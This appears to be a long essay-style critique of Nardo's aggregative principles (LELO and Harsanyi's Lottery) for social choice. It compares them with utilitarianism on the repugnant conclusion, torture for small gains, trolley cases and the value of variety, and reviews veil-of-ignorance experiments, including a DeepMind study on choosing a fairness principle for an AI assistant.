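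More recent defences of utilitarianism start from weaker axioms. In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive a general version of the rule "maximise the expected sum of utilities" from weak dominance assumptions about risk and about individuals. One of these is statewise dominance, which is roughly the idea that a policy is better if it turns out better however the uncertainty is resolved. Together with their other axioms, it implies that society maximises expected utility, so they don't have to assume this. In *Classical Utilitarianism Revisited* (2025), Alexandrie derives total utilitarianism from weak axioms of dominance and anonymity (the idea that it doesn't matter who has which life), and argues that the result is immune to the main ethical objections to earlier derivations.

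But Alexandrie's derivation also assumes that the well-being of a life is the integral of its momentary utility. This assumption is close to condition 2 for LELO, applied to the stages of one life, and *Well-Being and Time* denies it. Someone who thinks the shape of a life matters could accept all of Alexandrie's axioms about society without being committed to the conclusion.

### Correcting the model of choice

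Nardo lists inherited irrationality as the most severe objection to aggregativism. If people's preferences are circular, the planner's may be too. Suppose the planner prefers policy A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay a little for each improvement. Starting from A, the planner pays to move to C, then to B, then back to A, and has made three payments for nothing. A maximiser avoids this because it ranks policies by a number, and such a ranking can't be circular.

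Nardo expects the planner to be about as hard to exploit as a typical person, and people mostly get by. This is only moderately reassuring, because a government has many opponents who search for its inconsistencies, while few people have any.

Nardo's stronger reply is that utilitarians have the same problem. Total, average and worst-off utilitarianism all start with a personal utility function, and a person with circular preferences doesn't have one, since v(A) > v(B) > v(C) > v(A) is impossible. This is a good reply to anyone who defines welfare by what people prefer. It is weaker against a utilitarian who measures welfare by how good people's experiences feel, because a person's pleasures and pains could be well ordered even if their choices are inconsistent.

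A utilitarian could also idealise people, correcting their biases and inconsistencies, before working out v. Nardo answers that an aggregativist can likewise apply ζ to the idealised person's choices, but Nardo is reluctant to do so. The idealised human might be so alien that nobody would have reason to defer to it, and it could "go off the rails" much as a maximiser can. Nardo cites Joe Carlsmith, who argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that there are many ways to idealise a person and that choosing among them seems arbitrary. Whatever the idealised person chose, we could still wonder whether to endorse it. Nardo therefore prefers a Π that models realistic behaviour.

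An aggregativist has another reason to be careful. If the corrected person satisfies all the expected-utility axioms and cares only about personal outcomes, then condition 1 holds and the planner is a utilitarian in the broad sense after all.

A more limited correction would avoid this. Refusing ever to torture anyone is consistent, and nobody can exploit it with a circle of trades. Suppose Π removes a fixed set of forbidden options and then picks the remaining option with the highest v. This planner has no circular preferences, and it keeps the prohibition guarantee for everything in the forbidden set. But it does not maximise any function of social outcomes alone, because two options with the same outcome can differ in whether they are forbidden. Nardo's choice between faithful imitation and an alien maximiser therefore leaves out a middle position, although somebody would have to decide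 which refusals are scruples and which are biases.

Alexandrie did not claim to know where an idealised person's authority comes from. If there are objective truths about what we ought to do, Alexandrie found it plausible that moral views must satisfy the axioms. Alexandrie thought this was less clear if there are no such truths, but that every moral view would then be hard to justify. Alexandrie suggested that the discussion was close to the point where no further justification can be given, and ended it there.

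### Choices that leave everyone worse off

Under the Pareto principle, one outcome is better than another if everybody is better off in it. The commenter who raised the point about the veil of ignorance also showed that LELO with discounting violates this principle.

By default, Amy will be born first with welfare 98, and Bobby second with welfare 100. The planner can instead have Bobby born first with 99 and Amy second with 97, which leaves both worse off. If the second life counts for a fraction d of the first, the default scores 98 + 100d and the alternative 99 + 97d. The alternative scores higher when d is less than a third. For lives of 80 years, this takes a discount rate above about 1.4% a year.

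Nardo concedes that LELO violates Pareto, and can imagine accepting an offer of this kind in their own life. But Nardo argues that human psychology limits the damage, since people are not imprudent enough to accept extreme suffering just to reorder their experiences. Making Π more patient or using idealisation to remove its sensitivity to order would also help, but Nardo accepts that such changes make the chooser more alien. Nardo describes a trade-off between realistic human behaviour and argmax, in which making a planner less prone to human irrationality also makes it more likely to go badly wrong.

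This particular violation has a simpler remedy that leaves Π unchanged. In Nardo's formula, the list π is the same in every social outcome. If Amy is first on the list, she stays first even in the outcome where she is born second, and harming both people lowers the score from 98 + 100d to 97 + 99d. The objection works only if the list is reordered by birth in each outcome, as MacAskill's description suggests. But somebody has to choose the order of a fixed list, and Alexandrie doubted that any order was non-arbitrary. Nardo defended birth order partly because it puts past people first in every outcome, so a choice between two futures doesn't depend on how many people lived in ancient Egypt.

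A fixed list doesn't help with novelty. Suppose Amy has a wonderful life, and the planner can give Bobby either an identical life or a different one that is slightly worse for him. A planner who expects to live both lives, and who would be bored by repeating one, may choose the worse life for Bobby. But Bobby wouldn't be bored, because he has never lived Amy's life.

The lottery has a similar problem if the planner values certainty. Suppose everyone would slightly prefer to die on Tuesday rather than Monday. A planner who hates not knowing the day might have everyone die on Monday rather than let half of them live until Tuesday, although each person would die on a definite day under either policy. In both cases the planner is responding to repetition or uncertainty in the imagined prospect that is not in anyone's real life. These choices also violate monotonicity, Nardo's own requirement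 that combining better lives should yield a better result. Condition 2 would prevent them, because it makes the value of the combined prospect depend only on the value of each life in it.

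## Cases that divide the two views, and what people choose

LELO and Harsanyi's Lottery match total and average utilitarianism only if people value sequences by adding and gambles by averaging. Where real people do something else, the aggregative principles and utilitarianism give different answers. In the third post, Nardo discusses several such cases and argues that the aggregative answer is usually closer to our moral intuitions. Most of these arguments rest on guesses about what people would choose, some of which can be compared with evidence.

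### A longer life or a better one

Derek Parfit introduced the repugnant conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Under total utilitarianism, enough lives barely worth living outweigh a small population, however good the lives in it are. For example, ten people who each live for 80 years at a welfare of 10 a year have a total welfare of 8,000. A total utilitarian must prefer 101 people who live equally long at a welfare of 1 a year, because their total is 8,080. An average utilitarian avoids this, but has to say that adding a happy person makes things worse if that person is slightly less happy than everyone else.

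Under LELO, the question is whether someone would rather live for 800 years at a quality of life of 10 or for 8,080 years at a quality of 1. Nardo expects most people to want something between maximum length and maximum quality, and so describes LELO as a compromise between the total and average views. The comparison involves populations of different sizes. Nardo's opening post set such cases aside, but LELO can still handle them because a list of lives can be any length.

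Nardo expects a compromise mainly because people discount the future. Suppose the planner discounts continuously at 1% a year. A welfare of w a year for T years then scores 100w(1 − e^(−T/100)). The ten good lives score almost exactly 1,000. Lives at a welfare of 1 can never score more than 100 in total, however many there are, so the small population scores higher.

Unfortunately, the planner would also prefer one person living for eleven years at a welfare of 10, which scores 104, to an endless succession of people at a welfare of 1. The planner would care very little about adding more good lives. The first life at a welfare of 10 adds 551 to the score, but the eleventh adds only 0.18. MacAskill hoped that his thought experiment would make people care about generations thousands of years away, but a planner who discounts like this has almost no reason to. A lower discount rate raises the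 limit on how much the future can be worth but doesn't remove it.

People may reject the longer life for other reasons. In *Mill on Utilitarianism* (1997), Roger Crisp imagines a soul that can have either the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who lived to 77, or the life of an oyster, whose only experience is a mild pleasure like floating very drunk in a warm bath. The oyster can live as long as the soul likes. If pleasure simply adds up, a long enough oyster life must be better, yet few people would choose it. Utilitarians can reply that nobody can picture a billion years, so we judge the oyster's life by a small piece of it. The oyster also has no friends or music, while the people in Parfit's large population might have both, along with enough suffering to nearly cancel them out. A preference for Haydn's life over the oyster's may therefore not carry over to Parfit's case.

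Three studies in *End Effects of Rated Life Quality* (Diener, Wirtz and Oishi, 2001) provide some evidence on how people judge extra years of life. Participants rated a wonderful life that ended abruptly above one with additional, mildly pleasant years, a result the researchers called the James Dean effect. They also rated a terrible life more highly if it continued for some moderately bad years. Participants neglected how long a life lasted, and extra years affected their ratings less in the middle of a life than at the end.

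A planner who judged LELO's sequence this way would avoid the repugnant conclusion, but would think it worse to add mildly happy people at the end of a flourishing civilisation and better to add moderately miserable people at the end of a wretched one. Average utilitarianism has much the same implications, which its critics regard as a serious objection. The ratings also conflict with discounting, because they give the most weight to the end of the sequence, while discounting gives the most weight to the beginning.

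However, these results are ratings, and Π is a model of choices. *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* (Rozin and Stellar, 2009) reports that participants worked from brief life narratives, so they were judging somebody else's finished life. A contented 60-year-old who could have ten more mildly pleasant years would surely take them, even if they made for a worse life story.

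LELO does better with a variant in *The Repugnant Lifespan Conclusion*, a forum post about length of life. Two people who live happily for 79 years seem better than one who lives for 80, three who live for 78 seem better still, and the post continues the series until everyone lives for only a minute. If each step costs everybody a year and adds only one person, a total utilitarian would stop at 40 people who live for 41 years, because the total falls after that. But 80 years contain about 42 million minutes, so 43 million equally happy one-minute lives beat one full life on the total view. The post calls the sequential version a "FrankenWorm", a mind that is Alice for a minute, then Bob, then Charlie, and its author doubts that it matters as much as a normal person. A planner following LELO would imagine facing this future, and nearly everyone would prefer the 80-year life, in which they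 could learn a trade or raise a child.

A commenter on the third post asked about the procreation asymmetry, the view that creating miserable people is bad but creating happy people is not good. Nardo answered that if the person in the model would give up more to avoid an extra miserable lifetime than to gain an extra happy one, a LELO planner would do the same for society. Nardo guessed that the ratio of people's aversion to misery to their desire for joy might be about 70 to 30. But believers in the asymmetry think the second number should be zero, often because nobody misses out if a happy person never exists, whereas someone who turns down an extra lifetime does. LELO can't represent that difference, because the planner already exists and expects to live every life.

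### Torture for the sake of small gains

Suppose a policy would slightly benefit everyone except one person, who would suffer a lifetime of torture. If the policy lowers the victim's welfare by 1,000 units and raises everyone else's by 0.001, total and average utilitarians must accept it once it has more than a million beneficiaries. Nardo thinks no number of such small benefits could justify it. Someone who ranks societies by their worst-off member would also reject the policy.

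With a population of 8 billion, Harsanyi's Lottery turns this into a one-in-eight-billion chance of torture and a near-certainty of a tiny benefit. Nardo suggests that people might refuse, because they value having no chance of torture. One possible reason is that people can't represent very small probabilities precisely, and treat any below some threshold as if they were at it. That might protect a single victim, but if the threshold is one in a million, the planner reacts the same way to one victim as to 8,000, and so has no reason to reduce the number from 8,000 to one.

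The philosopher Alastair Norcross has argued that people accept small risks of death for small conveniences, for example when they drive to the shops. American roads see a little over one death for every 100 million miles of driving, so a driver runs a one-in-eight-billion risk of death in roughly the first 20 metres. Torture may be worse than death, but people also accept a small risk of terrible burns when they fry food. A planner who treats the lottery the way people treat everyday risks will accept the policy, as the utilitarian does.

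Nardo thinks LELO is stricter than the lottery because its planner is certain to live the victim's life and can't ignore it, however many comfortable lives follow. The writer Brian Tomasik, who persuaded Nardo about extreme suffering, similarly argues that a self-interested person would not want the whole sequence of lives if one of them contained such suffering.

This depends on when the torture happens. Nardo's example puts it first. If the victim is instead thirty-first in line and the planner discounts at 1% a year, the torture has about one 26-billionth of the weight it would have at the start. The planner would then accept it to raise the first person's welfare by a thousandth of a unit a year, unless it lowered the victim's welfare by more than 26 million units a year. Real people might well refuse to trade distant agony for a trivial gain now. But if they refuse, they aren't discounting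 everything at a constant rate, which Nardo's answer to the repugnant conclusion requires them to do.

Refusing to let small benefits add up can also leave everyone worse off. Parfit considered the principle that we should give one person an extra year of life rather than give any number of other people an extra minute each. If a community of just over a million people applies this principle once for the benefit of each member, everyone gains a year. If the community had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained about a million minutes, which is nearly two years. Torture may be different, since perhaps no number of small pleasures would make up for it even within one life.

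A middle view is that many small claims can together outweigh some larger claims but not others. Liao and Lim (2024), in *Lives, Limbs, and Liver Spots*, call this limited aggregation, and note that Norcross and Patrick Tomlin have accused it of violating principles of rational choice such as transitivity. The difficulty arises in a series of harms that runs from torture down to a mild headache, each slightly less bad than the one before. If enough people with each harm outweigh any given number with the harm before it, transitivity implies that enough headaches outweigh one person's torture. Nardo's planner can avoid this conclusion because human preferences need not be transitive, but the planner can then be exploited.

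### The man on the footbridge

A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A planner who is equally likely to be any of the six people has a five-in-six chance of dying if the trolley continues and a one-in-six chance if they divert it. Nardo and the utilitarian agree that the planner should divert it. The public also seems to favor saving more people, at least when that doesn't require killing anyone. In *The Intensive Care Lifeboat*, a survey about rationing in neonatal intensive care, the overwhelming majority of respondents sent a lifeboat to save five people rather than one.

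In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a large man in front of the trolley. A simple utilitarian would push him. Nardo thinks an aggregative planner probably would not, because most people would refrain from murder even if it improved their own odds of survival.

But pushing the man reduces the planner's chance of death from five in six to one in six, just as diverting the trolley did, so someone who cared only about their own prospects would do both or neither. As with torture, the refusal to push has to come from scruples in Π rather than self-interest. Nardo's planner would be relying on an existing moral rule against killing, so anyone who doubted the rule would learn nothing from the thought experiment.

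It is also unclear whom the planner would be killing. In the imagined prospect, the planner might have any of the six people's lives, so pushing the man is a gamble with the planner's own life. People are often willing to take such gambles when the odds are good. Whether the planner refuses then depends on how much of the real situation, in which the man on the bridge is a stranger, remains in the imagined one.

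One set of experiments suggests that imagining the lottery makes people more willing to push. In *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman (2019) used dilemmas that included the footbridge. They first asked participants what they would want if they did not know which of the affected people they would be. Participants then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, and gave more utilitarian answers than people who had skipped the first step. This shift doesn't mean most people would push the man, but it is the opposite of what Nardo's argument would lead one to expect.

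### Different books and the same religion

People like novelty in their own lives, so a planner following LELO would rather that Alice and Bob read different books. In a comment on *Population ethics and the value of variety*, Nardo adds that if people want to keep the same religious practice throughout their lives, the planner would rather that Alice and Bob share one. Nardo considers this a strength of LELO, because it can account for valuing both diversity and tradition, while total and average utilitarianism cannot.

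The post argues only for variety. To Nardo, ten equally happy people who all differ seem more valuable than ten who are exactly alike, and a hundred identical copies of our universe seem hardly better than one. Nardo thinks variety matters more for some goods than for others. Eating the same ice cream twice, with amnesia in between, is plausibly twice as good as eating it once, but a musician who wrote a song, forgot it and then wrote it again would be in a "horrorshow".

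Another commenter objected with a choice between rescuing eleven identical people and ten different ones. The eleven could argue that there are more of them, and separate people need not mind having copies. The post's author replied that identical people might value themselves less, and might even prefer to save someone different, but conceded that not everyone would share this intuition. It is hard to see why a person's life should matter less to them because someone elsewhere is living an identical one. A utilitarian can also explain much of the appeal of variety without LELO, because listeners get only one song if ten musicians all write the same one.

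The religious example seems more worrying. Bob may be content with a religion that isn't Alice's. A planner who wants their religions to match, because changing religion within one life would be unsettling, has a reason to make Bob convert. But converting would put Bob through that same upheaval, which he would have avoided if left alone.

### Choosing a rule behind a veil

Several experiments have asked people to choose rules for a group without knowing their own place in it. The best known are by the political scientists Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, who ran 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. They offered four principles and let the groups propose others. One of their sample problems has four possible distributions of household income, each with five income classes. If the classes are equally large, the principles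 lead to these choices:

| Principle | Lowest income | Average income |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $12,000 | $21,600 |
| Highest floor | $15,000 | $18,200 |
| Highest average with a floor of $14,000 | $14,000 | $21,200 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 between top and bottom | $13,000 | $20,000 |

In the basic design, students read about the principles, passed a test on them and made four practice choices for real money, at $1 for every $10,000 of income. The group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If it agreed unanimously on a principle, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted the principle and assigned each student an income class at random. If not, they drew from all the distributions.

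Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, 78% chose to maximise the average while guaranteeing a floor. Ten groups chose the highest average, and only one chose the highest floor, which was the experimenters' version of Rawls's principle. Every group that was allowed to keep talking reached unanimity. The seven groups that failed to agree were in Poland, where the experimenters ended the discussion at the first impasse.

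Frohlich and Oppenheimer conclude that the results support neither Rawls nor Harsanyi. They seem right about Rawls. But Harsanyi's planner maximises average utility, and the principle offered in the experiment maximises average income. If utility is the logarithm of income, the distribution in the third row of the table has the highest average utility of the four, so a follower of Harsanyi could choose it too. A fixed floor still doesn't quite match Harsanyi's view, because it rules out going below the floor however much everyone else would gain.

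The groups agreed much more on the kind of rule than on the size of the floor. The average floor was between about $10,300 and $11,300 at the three North American universities and about $19,700 in Warsaw. The students considered more than their own winnings. They argued about incentives to work and what people deserve, and one who hoped to be rich said, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry."

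In a later experiment on income distribution, Michelbach and colleagues found that individuals tended to weigh several principles at once, though a considerable minority gave priority to the worst-off, as Rawls would. Their weightings depended especially on sex and race. Frohlich and Oppenheimer had found that students' backgrounds did not predict what their groups chose, perhaps because members had to persuade one another. It therefore matters for Nardo's account whether Π describes a person deciding alone or after half an hour of debate with four others.

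In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues at DeepMind ran five online studies in which 2,508 people chose a principle for an AI assistant. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees with the assistant's help, in fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were human. Participants chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some knew which field they had when they chose, and others chose behind the veil, before finding out.

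Most of those behind the veil told the assistant to help the worst-off. In the first study, their odds of choosing this principle were 9.3 times those of people who knew their field, though the confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. In the next three studies, the odds ratios were 2.6, 2.2 and 4.5. These results don't contradict Frohlich and Oppenheimer's, because participants had only two principles to choose from and could not pick a mixture.

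Participants' reasons make it harder to derive social choices from self-interest. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. Weidinger and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, in which people behind a veil gave more priority to the worst-off when their decision affected others than when it affected only themselves. Harsanyi's Lottery is meant to make these two decisions the same. If people treat them differently, a model of how they gamble for themselves will mispredict what they choose for a group, even when they have the same chance of ending up in each position.

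Choices to help the worst-off also proved fairly durable when people made them behind the veil. In the second study, Weidinger and colleagues gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Among those who had chosen to help the worst-off and would now gain by switching, 66% of the people who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of the others. Only 29% of the people who had chosen the largest harvest behind the veil repeated that choice when they would gain by switching.

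The fifth study labelled the principles "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them, and showed participants only charts of the results. The veil then had no statistically significant effect on which principle they chose. Nardo's Π takes as input the options and the personal outcomes they lead to, but not the wording used to present them.
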